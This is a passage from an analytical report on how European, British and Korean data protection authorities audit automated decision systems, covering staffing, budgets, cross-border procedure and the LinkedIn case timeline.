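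The ICO has also audited police use of facial recognition. It published reports on the South Wales and Gwent forces in August 2025 and on Essex and Leicestershire in March 2026, and planned to audit Greater Manchester in April, according to its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). The ICO called the results encouraging because the forces had processes for identifying risks to lawfulness and fairness. A force can have good processes and still use software that misidentifies people, so error rates need a separate check.

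### The EDPB's coordinated actions

Each year many of Europe's data protection authorities examine the same topic in a programme that the EDPB coordinates. They have never chosen automated decisions. The topics so far have been cloud services in the public sector, data protection officers, the right of access, the right to erasure and, in 2026, the duties to inform people.

The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 authorities took part in the 2025 action on erasure and contacted 7,943 organisations, of which 764 (less than 10%) replied. Four authorities that had written to very many organisations pulled the average down, with response rates between 0.6% and 14%. The other authorities that ran fact-finding exercises got replies from at least 60% of the organisations they contacted. Some organisations may have feared that a reply would lead to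 an investigation, and others had no erasure procedure to describe.

Nine authorities formally investigated three to nine organisations each, between 27 and 81 in total, and every organisation they contacted replied. The power to compel an answer evidently works, at least for questions about erasure, but authorities used it on few organisations.

Most of the programme was a questionnaire about how organisations handle requests to delete data. Only some authorities also asked for internal documents. An inspector could instead submit a deletion request and then search the organisation's databases and back-ups to check whether the data had gone. Several authorities let organisations reply anonymously, which may encourage honesty but makes it impossible for the authorities to visit those that give worrying answers.

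Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Real compliance was probably worse, because organisations without a procedure had more reason not to reply.

The EDPB chose erasure partly because authorities receive many complaints about it. That is a reasonable way to help people who complain, but it means that even a programme that doesn't wait for complaints can miss problems people rarely complain about. In the replies, job applicants and employees seemed less likely than customers to ask for erasure. If they are equally reluctant to complain about automated hiring, an authority that picks topics by the number of complaints will be slow to investigate it.

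The 2026 action is more directly related to automated decisions. On 19 March, the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced that 25 authorities would check how organisations comply with Articles 12 to 14, which include the duty to tell people about automated decision-making. LDA Brandenburg, the authority in that German state, is concentrating on recruitment agencies. It had already included a case about online recruiting in its report for 2025.

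The authorities planned to compare their findings in the second half of 2026 before drafting a joint report. The EDPB adopted the last two reports in January 2025 and February 2026, so the results will probably come in early 2027. They may show how many recruitment agencies mention scoring software in their privacy notices. But an agency that wrongly believes a human makes its decisions would see no reason to mention the software, and the case of the British employers suggests that this mistake is common.

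### South Korea's advance inspections

Since September 2023, South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has been able to inspect an organisation where it sees a high risk of a breach, without waiting for something to go wrong. If it finds a violation, it recommends a remedy, and the organisation has ten days to say whether it accepts. If the organisation refuses or does not follow through, the commission can open a formal investigation.

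The commission soon used this power on AI services. Between November 2023 and March 2024 it inspected OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn. It found that the companies broadly met the basic requirements but had several weaknesses. Data collected from the web for training could contain national identity numbers and card details, and some companies did not make it clear enough that staff might read what users typed. The commission recommended better filtering and clearer notices, and offered to send the companies lists of web pages that exposed Koreans' personal data.

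In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea while the commission examined it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another company in China without their consent, and recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts deleted. The app returned to Korean app stores a few days later. DeepSeek had a strong reason to cooperate, because it was losing new users throughout the inspection.

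The Korean inspections are as fast as voluntary audits, but companies face a consequence for refusing, which the British recruitment audits lacked. However, the Korean inspections mainly examined what data the companies collected and where it went. They did not test how software makes decisions about people, so they provide little evidence of whether the commission could run such tests.

### What journalists measured

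Journalists have tested the outputs of several welfare algorithms more thoroughly than the British and European programmes tested any system. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, worked with other media on the three investigations below, published between 2023 and 2025.

| System | What the journalists obtained | Main finding | Who had examined it before |
|---|---|---|---|
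| Rotterdam, welfare fraud | The model, its code and, by accident, its training data | Being a woman, a parent or a poor speaker of Dutch raised the risk score | The city's court of audit |
| Sweden, benefit fraud | Figures on people selected for checks in 2017 | The system selected women, low earners and people with foreign backgrounds disproportionately often | A government inspectorate |
| Amsterdam, welfare applications | Versions of the model and results from a pilot | The city corrected a bias against migrants, and the pilot then showed one against Dutch nationals | The city and outside consultants |

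The journalists had the Rotterdam model on their own computers, so they could run the paired test described above by changing one characteristic at a time and comparing the scores. This test needs no cooperation once the tester has the model. It shows how a characteristic affects the score, but the scores alone can't show how many people the city wrongly investigated.

Sweden's social insurance agency refused to give journalists its model. They instead used data that an inspectorate had collected for its own review, which let them compare who the system had selected but not test why. Unequal selection does not prove discrimination by itself, since one group might make more false claims. Testing for discrimination also requires the results of the checks, to see how many people in each group had done nothing wrong.

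Amsterdam is the best example of what testing adds to a review of documents. The city had consulted experts, used a fairly simple model and adjusted it until the known bias largely disappeared. An auditor who read the documents would probably have approved it. A new bias appeared only when the city tried the model on real applicants, and the city then abandoned the project.

The journalists had earlier information to work from in all three cases. The Rotterdam court of audit had warned of possible bias in 2021, and the city stopped using the model that year. The Swedish inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the system did not treat people equally, but the agency disputed this and kept using it. Public auditors can therefore find such problems, but neither of these bodies was a data protection authority, and the Swedish inspectorate could not make the agency stop.

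In January 2023 Britain's ICO reported on an inquiry into algorithms in the welfare system that covered 11 local councils and the Department for Work and Pensions. It found no evidence that the algorithms had harmed claimants and was satisfied that people made the final decisions. Campaigners later used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis by the department, dated February 2024, which found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups of claimants in a model that flags suspicious requests for benefit advances. The ICO may not have examined that model, and a disparity in who gets checked does not show that anyone wrongly lost money. But the department found the disparity by measuring outcomes, whereas the ICO had relied mainly on asking organisations how they used their systems.

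The department is now testing another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review. It says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Employers made a similar claim to the ICO about their recruitment tools. The ICO has been in talks with the department about automated decisions and said in March 2026 that it would publish its conclusions later in the year. To test the department's claim about staff, the ICO would need the same kind of records that an authority would need to examine the role of the bank's clerk.

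An authority can demand such records, which journalists usually can't, but it is much harder for it to tell whether the records are complete. A company could mislead an auditor by supplying an older version of its model, or by having clerks work more slowly during the visit. The auditor could detect an older model by running past applications through it and comparing the results with the decisions customers actually received. The British recruitment audits didn't include this check, and the companies audited had agreed to take part. The audits are therefore good evidence that an authority can find faults when a company cooperates, but almost no evidence of how well it would do if a company resisted.

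## Staff, skills and what regulators say about them

An authority needs employees with the skills and time to test a bank's model, and many regulators say they are short of both. Their most detailed account is in *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The agency held 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, it spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of cooperation with other authorities and an official in charge of complaints or investigations.

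### What the interviewees said

Most interviewees said that complaints take staff away from own-initiative investigations, because the GDPR requires authorities to respond to each one. Many complaints are minor, such as disputes over a neighbour's security camera, which came up in most interviews. One interviewee pointed out that people cannot complain about what they do not see, and that much of the digital world is hidden from them.

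Official figures fit this account. According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the authorities receive over 100,000 complaints a year and had opened over 20,000 own-initiative investigations since 2018, or roughly one investigation for every 28 complaints. But the Commission also says that authorities may divide their resources among their tasks as they see fit, so part of the imbalance may be a choice. Either way, authorities have more incentive to handle complaints than to start inspections, because people can take them to court for leaving a complaint unanswered but not for failing to inspect.

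Recruitment was another common worry. Interviewees in almost ten countries said their authority had too few IT experts, and one authority had only two. In at least eight countries, specialists moved to private companies after the authority had trained them. Some authorities have to hire through general civil service competitions, which attract generalists, and national rules can stop them from offering higher pay. One interviewee said staff numbers had grown by 30% in two years, but some new colleagues left within a year because of the pay.

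Not all regulators have high turnover. Employees of France's data protection authority have worked there for an average of seven years and three months, according to CNIL (2026). That average covers all staff, though, and engineers may leave much sooner than lawyers.

Several interviewees said authorities were mostly unprepared to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI. Most said their own authority had handled almost no cases involving them, so they were largely predicting how it would cope. One interviewee gave a more informative, practical example, explaining that staff who copied a company's server during an unannounced inspection would not know how to get past its security, although the police would. FRA adds that authorities without technical staff have to rely on what the company tells them, which was also the main weakness of the British recruitment audits.

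Some authorities lack even enough money for travel, which limited investigations to the capital in two countries. One authority asked notaries to carry out inspections elsewhere, but these inspections were often useless, so its own staff had to go anyway.

### How far to trust the interviews

Every interviewee worked for an organisation that would benefit from a larger budget, and FRA did not check their statements. It also kept their names, countries and authorities confidential, so readers cannot check a complaint about money against the authority's accounts. People at authorities that had received large increases still said they needed more. Their work may have grown faster than their budgets, but managers of public bodies also rarely say they have enough.

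Two details make the interviews more convincing because they suggest that interviewees were not mainly lobbying for resources. Interviewees from six countries said their authority had enough staff. At two authorities, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. Managers negotiate the budget, so one would expect them to complain most if the interviews were mainly lobbying.

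Government reviews in a few countries also support regulators' claims. Lithuania's justice ministry concluded in 2021 that the country's data protection authority would need twice as many employees to do its job, and three studies for the Dutch justice ministry confirmed that the Dutch authority had financial problems. A ministry has less reason than a regulator to exaggerate the shortage, since the money comes from the government.

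The finding that authorities were unprepared may also be out of date. The interviews ended seven months after ChatGPT was released, before most authorities had dealt with a case about generative AI and while the AI Act was still a proposal. Some authorities have since learned a lot about the technology.

The finding about complaints has held up better. The Dutch authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75% more than the year before, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). Most were about organisations that refused to disclose what data they held or to delete it. Data Protection Commission (2026), a summary from Ireland's authority, reports a 45% increase in new cases from individuals. CNIL's *Annual report*, an English summary of its work in 2025, also describes a large rise in complaints and says its resources have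 not kept up. Unless the authorities have become much faster at handling complaints, they probably have even less time to look for breaches that nobody reports.

### Counting staff and money

In 2020 Brave carried out an early survey of the technology specialists at Europe's data protection authorities. Brave makes a web browser that competes with Google's, and it wanted tougher enforcement against large technology companies. ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* reports that only five of the 28 national authorities had more than ten specialists examining the technology industry. Germany had 101, or 29% of the European total, followed by Spain with 36, France with 28 and the United Kingdom with 22. The other 24 countries averaged about seven. The United Kingdom's total was low for a regulator of the ICO's size, with 680 employees and the largest budget in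 Europe. The survey also doesn't show how many of these specialists could audit a scoring model, which takes different skills from tracing advertising cookies.

Newer figures mostly cover total staff. EDPB (2023) lists each authority's staff from 2020 to 2024. The authorities supplied the data in late 2023, so the 2024 figures partly reflect planned staffing. Ireland's number for 2025 comes from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and Austria's from noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* gives the Dutch budget.

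| Authority | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| France | 303 posts (2025) | €30.2 million (2025) |
| Ireland | 295 (end of 2025) | About €30 million (2025) |
| Netherlands | 260 (2024) | €37 million (2024) |
| Italy | 178 (2024) | About €50 million (2024) |
| Austria | 53, plus 19 interns (2024) | Cut for 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 680 (2020) | €61 million (2020) |

The Irish and Italian budgets are estimates. *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that Ireland's authority asked for €10 million more to reach €39.8 million, which implies that it had about €30 million. Brave's survey put the Italian authority's budget at €30.1 million in 2020, and the EDPB reports that it had grown by 67% by 2024. The British figures are too old to show what the ICO can do today.

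Most authorities grew quickly after 2020. Ireland's went from 145 employees to 295 in five years, and the Dutch authority from 184 to 260 in four. Growth has not continued everywhere. According to an Assemblée nationale record, CNIL's chair told the French parliament that CNIL's budget was stable between 2024 and 2025 and its staff numbers had hardly changed.

The budget of Austria's data protection authority more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, one of the largest increases in Europe, but the government then cut it. The authority had used interns to make up for a shortage of permanent posts. The interns have to leave after 12 months, and noyb says the authority can no longer replace most of them. The authority has also announced that it will open cases on its own initiative only when an outside submission gives it a "sufficiently concrete suspicion" of a serious violation.

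noyb takes this to mean that the authority will stop investigating companies on its own initiative. That goes slightly too far, since a good tip could still start a case, but random inspections would be impossible. It is also unclear whether the authority could have opened its investigation of the jobseeker program under this policy, because that case followed public criticism. noyb has an interest here too. It files many complaints in Austria and has to wait for the results.

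One way to compare regulators' workloads is to divide complaints by staff. France's authority received 20,150 complaints in 2025, or about 67 for each of its 303 posts. Ireland's received 16,160 new cases, or about 55 for each of its 295 employees. By this measure, the workload per person is about a fifth higher in France.

The comparison is not very sound. Ireland counts "new cases from individuals", which may include matters that France would not call a complaint. French staff also handled 32,262 requests to check files on people's behalf. Most of these were left over from 2024 and concerned a national register of bank accounts. Irish staff lead long inquiries into large technology companies such as TikTok, but these inquiries hardly affect the ratio.

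Austria's data protection authority received 3,813 complaints in 2024, which is 72 per employee without interns and 53 with them. Whether interns are counted determines whether Austria has the heaviest workload of the three countries or the lightest. The ratio also counts a dispute over a neighbour's camera the same as a complaint about a bank's scoring model, which could occupy several people for a year.

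### Outside experts, training and special units

The EDPB fills some of the gaps in expertise through its Support Pool of Experts, a programme that pays outside specialists to write reports and build tools. It published the results of seven projects in 2025 and started nine more. In one project, Kris Shrishak explained how to evaluate algorithms for bias and how people can exercise their rights when an AI system uses their data. In another, Isabel Barbera set out a method for managing the privacy risks of large language models, with examples such as a customer service chatbot.

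Two of the projects were training courses, mainly for people outside the authorities. Marco Almada wrote one for data protection officers, who advise organisations on compliance, and Enrico Glerean wrote the other for security professionals and developers. Better-trained developers may cause fewer breaches, but the courses do not directly give an authority more inspectors.

The most practical result is a program for auditing websites, which helps an investigator record and evaluate what a site does during a visit. A new version lets colleagues share their audits. The program works because any visitor can observe much of a website's behaviour, which is not true of a lender's scoring model.

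None of the seven projects assigned an expert to a particular investigation. Publication can also be slow for such a fast-moving subject. The EDPB released Shrishak's report ten months after he finished it. It is now preparing online versions of the two training courses that outsiders can propose changes to.

In October 2025 the EDPB also held a training event on AI and AI auditing for 50 people from 24 countries. A member of the Dutch authority's staff led a practical session on creating an algorithm, and speakers from CNIL and the EU's own data protection supervisor described audits of AI models. Other experts taught participants to analyse the ready-made components that developers build into apps. These skills are useful, but the event trained only about two people per country, so a small authority may lose half of what it gained if one of them takes a job in the private sector.

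The EDPB is also short of staff. In 2025 it had 47 employees, including administrative support staff, and a budget of €8.8 million. The head of its secretariat, Isabelle Vereecken, said in its annual report that she had been too cautious in her early requests for staff and that current numbers no longer matched the workload. The EDPB secured an increase for 2026.

Some national authorities have set up their own specialist units. Since 2023, the Dutch authority has coordinated the Dutch regulators that deal with algorithms. It analyses risks that affect several sectors and encourages the regulators to interpret rules the same way. This may help it spot a problem that appears in both banking and health care, but the regulators still need people to inspect the systems.

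CNIL set up an AI department in 2023. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes two newer projects: PANAME, a partnership for auditing whether AI models reveal personal data, and a tool for tracing open-source models. PANAME comes closer to technical examination than most of the EDPB's projects, but finding that a model reveals no personal data does not show whether it rejects good applicants.

Poland's authority has a Department of New Technologies whose staff advise colleagues in other departments. This seems sensible when technical expertise is scarce, since a complaints lawyer can ask an engineer for help with a single case. FRA presents the Polish and Dutch units as promising practices, but it did not test whether they led to better investigations.

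### Whether money is what holds them back

Authorities with more money do not consistently make more decisions using their corrective powers, such as reprimands, orders and fines. This suggests that money is not the main constraint. The table uses the EDPB's figures for 2022.

| Authority | Staff | Corrective decisions | Decisions per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 218 | 774 | 355 |
| Italy | 148 | 222 | 150 |
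| Hungary | 123 | 170 | 138 |
| France | 270 | 178 | 66 |
| Poland | 259 | 36 | 14 |
| Netherlands | 174 | 17 | 10 |

Spain's authority made about 36 times as many decisions per employee as the Dutch one. PPC Land gives a similar comparison for fines. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% between 2020 and 2024, but it imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases, while the Slovak authority's budget grew by 6% and it imposed fines in 6.84% of cases. The gap in decisions per employee doesn't show an equal gap in capability, because countries count and close cases differently and these totals again mix easy cases with hard ones.

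Regulators' output on automated decisions is a better test, though there are few cases to compare. Austria's authority banned the jobseeker program in 2020, when it had less than half its 2024 budget. It also decided the energy contract case fairly quickly. Hungary's authority, whose budget rose by only 11% in four years, opened the Budapest Bank emotion detection case on its own initiative. Italy's authority had about 134 employees when it investigated Deliveroo and Foodinho. The French and Irish authorities each have more than five times as many employees as Austria's, but neither decided any of the main platform or credit cases described earlier.

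French and Irish officials are not necessarily less skilled. CNIL, the French regulator, had to leave the Uber complaint to the Dutch authority, and the Irish regulator spends much of its time on other disputes with technology companies. In Austria, the campaign group noyb prepares complaints carefully and sends them to the local authority. There are so few cases that one active group can make more difference than a large budget.

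The smaller authorities also worked mostly with evidence that was easy to obtain, such as email timestamps and an organisation's own documents. The larger authorities have more money, but so far it has not clearly led them to go further. The published accounts of the Berlin, Hamburg and Dutch cases do not describe anyone running a scoring model on test applications.

Hiring more engineers might not cost a large authority very much. If CNIL hired ten more at €120,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost €1.2 million, or 4% of its budget, which a large authority could probably find if it made this a priority. In Austria, ten engineers would add almost a fifth to the authority's permanent staff. But a bigger budget does not help if civil service rules cap the salary at half of what a bank pays, because the authority will fill the posts with generalists or not at all.

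Money seems to matter most for detecting violations. When Austria's authority ran short of money, it restricted own-initiative cases and its opinions on draft laws but kept handling complaints because it had to. This is better evidence than an interviewee's opinion because the authority had to give something up. An authority without spare staff can still decide a well-documented complaint, but it is unlikely to investigate on its own initiative whether a clerk is simply signing every automated refusal.

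Better organisation can free up some staff time without a larger budget. Denmark's authority mapped how it handled cases and removed unnecessary steps, and processing times fell from between two and four years in 2015 to under a year in 2022. It used some of the saved time for advice and public information, though another authority might have used it for inspections.

A fairer test would count one authority's own-initiative investigations of decision-making software before and after a large increase in its staff. Ireland's authority, which has doubled its staff since 2020, would be a good candidate. The EDPB's published totals are not enough for this comparison because they combine such investigations with all the others.

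## Cross-border cases and how authorities cooperate

The staffing of Ireland's data protection authority matters to people outside Ireland, because its decisions under the one-stop shop apply in every member state where the company under investigation operates. This procedure has produced the largest GDPR fines and some of the longest cases.

### From a complaint in Lyon to a decision in Dublin

Suppose a man in Lyon applies to an online lender that has its EU headquarters in Dublin and customers in twelve member states. Software refuses him, and he complains to the French authority. The case then goes through these steps:

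1. The French authority works out whether the case is cross-border and who should lead it. The lead authority is normally the one where the company has its central administration in the EU, here Ireland's.
2. The Irish authority investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where the lender has customers.
3. It sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for instance that the draft overlooks a breach. They can also send comments, which cannot start a formal dispute.
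4. If nobody objects, the Irish authority adopts the decision. If somebody does, it can revise the draft and send it round again.
5. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, where the heads of the national authorities vote. The EDPB's decision on the disputed points binds the Irish authority, which must then issue a final decision that follows it.

An authority that cannot wait for this process can use an urgency procedure. It can take measures on its own territory for up to three months, so the French authority could stop the lender's software in France but not in Spain. For lasting measures, it must ask the EDPB, which has two weeks to answer once the file is complete. Authorities rarely use the procedure. By July 2024, authorities in five countries had adopted provisional measures and two authorities had asked for an urgent binding decision, according to the European Commission.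 The EDPB ordered final measures in one case, over Meta's use of personal data for advertising.

### What the authorities did in 2025

The EDPB reports that authorities registered 414 cross-border cases and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025. *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists 350 cases and 982 procedures for 2024. Cases therefore rose by 18% and procedures by 32%.

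The 1,299 procedures include 572 final decisions. The EDPB seems to count stages rather than cases, so a case that goes smoothly could appear twice, once for its draft decision and once for its final decision. Many of the 572 decisions must also concern complaints from earlier years. The share of final decisions, 44%, is therefore not a reliable completion rate.

Authorities also sent each other 4,200 voluntary requests for assistance, compared with 376 formal ones. The Commission found the same preference in earlier years and explained that voluntary requests carry no deadline and no strict duty to answer. They are therefore easy to send, but authorities can also easily ignore them. These totals don't show how many cases concerned automated decisions.

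### Two years without a binding decision

The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it takes as a sign of "progress in building consensus and cooperation". Other explanations are possible, and some fit the evidence better than others.

Chance is one possible explanation for the absence of disputes in 2025. Up to July 2024, lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions, and nine disputes had ended in a binding decision, a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, the 572 final decisions of 2025 would have come with three or four disputes, so zero looks like a real change. But according to the EDPB's list of lawsuits, at least seven of the nine disputes concerned Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or TikTok, all of which have Ireland's authority as their lead. A change in how one authority handles a few companies could therefore explain most of the drop.

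That authority had good reason to change, because all nine binding decisions told the lead authority to amend its draft. A lead authority that ignores an objection can therefore expect to lose. Ireland's authority also sued the EDPB over three of the decisions, arguing that the EDPB had exceeded its powers, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Irish authority in January 2025. Lead authorities thus have reason to write drafts that the others will accept, and the resulting consensus is partly a product of pressure.

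The Commission wrote in 2024 that each dispute also takes significant resources and delays the outcome for the people affected, and companies have challenged most of the resulting decisions in court. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025, a heavy load for an office of 47 people. An authority that moderately disagrees may prefer to send a comment and hope that the lead authority takes it seriously.

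Settlements are a weaker explanation for the decline in disputes. Authorities had resolved more than 20,000 complaints amicably by 2024, most often in Austria, Hungary, Luxembourg and Ireland, and a settled complaint leaves little to object to. But that total includes purely domestic complaints, and authorities were already settling cases when disputes were common.

Lead authorities may also have avoided hard cases. Ireland's fines against TikTok and, in October 2024, LinkedIn (€310 million) count against this. Both cases concerned users throughout Europe, and neither went to the EDPB for a binding decision. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for automated decisions, because a lead authority can leave the scoring software out of an investigation and decide the case on privacy notices alone. The number of objections that authorities raised and then withdrew would help settle this, but the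 EDPB's 2025 totals do not include it.

The most likely explanation is that authorities now negotiate earlier and less formally, partly because they learned from the nine decisions how a dispute would end. This saves time but makes disagreements harder for outsiders to see.

### Why so many cases go to Ireland

A company can influence which authority supervises it by choosing where to put its European headquarters. Since the EDPB tightened the test in February 2024, a headquarters determines the lead authority only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to put those decisions into practice. If the company's office in California makes these decisions, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act by itself.

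The Irish Data Protection Commission's decision *In the matter of LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company* (2024) applies this test. LinkedIn had about 1,200 employees in Dublin and said that a committee of its Irish board gave instructions to other companies in the group, including LinkedIn Corporation. The Commission accepted that the relevant decisions were made in Dublin. It cited LinkedIn's letters and privacy policy but no inspection of who had designed the advertising system. No other authority disputed the conclusion.

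Critics see Ireland's data protection authority as a bottleneck. *Microsoft prepares for 425m fine for targeted advertising on LinkedIn allegedly*, a note by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that the European Parliament criticised the authority because of investigations that were still open, and that the authority called the criticism "misplaced". In a Belgian case against Facebook, Belgium's authority pressed its Irish counterpart in April 2019 to answer a request for assistance as quickly as possible and received no response, according to an EU court judgment quoted in the LinkedIn decision.

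The case for the Irish authority rests on its workload, its legal care and its results. It leads cases against many of the world's largest technology companies while also handling thousands of ordinary complaints from people in Ireland. The Commission notes that companies often challenge decisions on procedural grounds, so a judge could annul a fine if the investigation was rushed. LinkedIn complained of unfair procedure even after having several chances to respond over six years. Ireland had imposed €2.8 billion of the roughly €4.2 billion in GDPR fines that the Commission counted in 2024, and half of its complaints closed within three months.

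These results are less impressive than they look. Large companies draw large fines wherever they are based, and the EDPB had ordered changes to most of the Irish drafts it reviewed. The three-month median covers all complaints, including simple domestic ones. The argument about legal care is stronger, because a fine achieves little if a court overturns it. But care alone does not explain the several gaps of more than a year between steps in the LinkedIn case.

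### LinkedIn, stage by stage

On 28 May 2018, three days after the GDPR took effect, La Quadrature du Net complained to the French authority on behalf of 8,540 people about how LinkedIn analysed its members' behaviour to choose advertisements for them. The group also filed similar complaints against Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, according to *Irish DPC fines LinkedIn €310m for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising breaches*, a summary by the law firm RPC.

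| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from France, opening of the inquiry | 28 May to 20 August 2018 | 12 weeks |
| Three rounds of questions and answers | August 2018 to November 2020 | 2 years 2 months |
| Statement of the issues | November 2020 to December 2021 | 1 year 2 months |
| Preliminary draft decision | December 2021 to April 2023 | 1 year 4 months |
| LinkedIn's reply, draft for other authorities | April 2023 to July 2024 | 1 year 3 months |
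| Other authorities' review, final decision | 11 July to 22 October 2024 | 3 months |

The whole case took almost six years and five months. Cooperation with the other authorities, which people often blame for delays, took only 4% of that time. Three authorities, from Italy, France and Bavaria, sent comments within the four weeks. The Irish authority changed parts of the draft in response, although LinkedIn argued that it should not have.

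LinkedIn was not the main cause of delay either. It took 222 days in total, less than a tenth of the case's duration, to answer the three sets of questions, comment on the draft statement of issues and reply to the preliminary decision. For about five years and three months, the next step was up to the Irish authority. For example, the authority waited more than 15 months after LinkedIn's first answers before asking a second set of questions, and then seven months before asking a third.

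The authority spent some of the first gap checking with its French counterpart that the complaint was valid, and it had many other cases. The dates cannot show how many people worked on LinkedIn or for how long, but they suggest that the case spent much of its time waiting in a queue. More staff or different priorities might have shortened the wait.

The complainants learned little about the inquiry's progress. More than two years into the case, an assistant commissioner in Dublin wrote to them that the inquiry was continuing and that LinkedIn would soon receive more questions (Dougan, 2020, *Avancement de votre plainte*). In 2021 the authority offered to show them its statement of the issues if they promised to keep it confidential. They refused, so they saw neither that document nor the preliminary decision.

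Meanwhile, in January 2020, LinkedIn stopped claiming that it needed to target advertisements to perform its contract with members. The authority therefore examined the company's legal grounds as they stood in May 2018 and in September 2020, and published its conclusions four years after the later date.

It found that none of LinkedIn's legal grounds was valid and that the company had treated members unfairly and informed them poorly. Besides the fine, it issued a reprimand and ordered LinkedIn to comply.

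The technical evidence came largely from LinkedIn. One dispute concerned the Insight Tag, code that LinkedIn's customers put on their websites. It sends LinkedIn data about visits to those sites, and LinkedIn tries to match the visits to its members. LinkedIn said that it used some of this data only for statistics, and that this use was unrelated to targeting. The authority accepted that the two uses were technically distinct, but it pointed to web pages where LinkedIn promoted the statistics to advertisers as a way to target advertisements better.

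This was a clever use of public evidence that required no engineer to inspect the system. But the authority's account of what happens to the data after it reaches LinkedIn relies on the company's written answers. Britain's recruitment audits had the same weakness.

### How long cross-border cases take

There is no published average duration for cross-border cases. The Commission's medians range from one month to a year depending on the country, but they cover all complaints, not just cross-border ones. The well-documented cases took much longer. The TikTok case lasted three years and seven months, and the three Uber cases lasted between three and a half years and just over six years.

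These cases are among the largest, so they took longer than is typical. Authorities could not reach 572 final decisions in a year if each took as long as LinkedIn's, and many of those decisions probably concern one person whose request for access or erasure went unanswered. Still, the long investigations better indicate what an authority would face with a complex automated system.

A national case can be quicker. Austria's authority took about 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025, to decide a case about tracking cookies in Microsoft's school software. It ordered Microsoft and Austrian education bodies to provide information and delete unnecessary cookies. But the case was also narrower than LinkedIn's, so the lack of a lead authority abroad explains only part of the difference in speed.

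### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has set time limits for cross-border cases in Regulation 2025/2518. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027, as Pingen notes. The limits cover complaints lodged and investigations opened after that date, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*. Cases already under way can continue without them.

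The text, the European Parliament and Council's *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), gives the authority that receives a complaint six weeks to pass it on. The presumed lead authority then has six weeks to confirm its role. After that, the main deadlines are:

- Three months to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues.
- 15 months to submit a draft decision, which the lead authority can extend once by up to 12 months if the case is complex.
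- 12 months for the draft in a simple case, if no other authority objects to the simpler procedure.
- One month to adopt the final decision after the period for objections ends without any.

A complex case without a dispute should therefore take no more than about two years and eight months. If the time limits had applied from when Ireland opened the LinkedIn inquiry, the draft would have been due in November 2020, even with the extension. The Irish authority sent it more than three and a half years later.

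The time limits are less strict than they sound, because a late decision is still valid. This at least prevents a company from escaping a fine through the regulator's delay. The complainant can go to court, where the judge must take the missed deadline into account when deciding whether the authority failed to handle the complaint. If the lead authority misses the extended deadline, another authority that warned of a need to protect people can take temporary measures in its own country without having to prove urgency.

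The regulation also requires authorities to raise some disagreements earlier. If they cannot agree on what a complaint-based investigation should cover, the lead authority must ask the EDPB to decide before the investigation goes further. In the Lyon case, the French authority could insist at this stage that investigators examine the scoring software as well as the lender's privacy notice. If it doesn't object to the scope then, it will usually be too late to do so when the draft arrives.

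Early resolution is meant for simpler complaints about individual rights, such as a complaint that a company ignored an access request. An authority can close such a complaint if it has evidence that the breach has ended and the complainant does not object within four weeks. The procedure also covers the rights in Article 22. The lender could give the man in Lyon a human review and approve his loan, and he would have little reason to object. The lead authority could still investigate how the software treats everyone else, but it would not have to.

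Deadlines may also encourage narrow investigations. An authority with 15 months and two IT experts can easily check a privacy notice, but it may hesitate to test a scoring model. The first evidence will take a while, because the draft decision on a complaint from April 2027 could be due as late as September 2028, or September 2029 with an extension. The EDPB will also have to publish the average duration of completed cross-border cases, which should finally allow a proper comparison.

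### One decision for the whole EU

The one-stop shop does have a large advantage in that one investigation can protect people in many countries. Some 8,500 people complained in France, and the resulting order protects LinkedIn members in 30 countries. Without a lead authority, each country might have had to investigate the same system, and they could have reached 30 different conclusions. LinkedIn would have had to defend itself in each country, and small authorities would probably not have tried to investigate.

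The drawback of having one lead authority is that complainants and other authorities depend on its skills and priorities. The French authority could not decide the Uber drivers' complaint and had to leave it to its Dutch counterpart. Other authorities also cannot easily repair a weak investigation at the end, because under the new regulation an objection must rest on the draft decision or the material in the shared file. If the lead authority never tested the software, the file will contain no test results to cite.

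Some authorities avoid the problem by using other laws. The one-stop shop does not apply to the rules on placing and reading cookies, which come from a separate directive, so France could fine Google directly in 2025 instead of sending the case to the Irish authority. Authorities have no such route for a loan refusal under Article 22.

Authorities could also pool their specialists through joint operations, which the GDPR allows. French or Dutch engineers, for example, could help Irish investigators examine a model. In the six years to July 2024, authorities started five such operations. They told the Commission that national procedures differed too much and that the rules for working together were unclear.

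## What courts did with the decisions, and whether fines were paid

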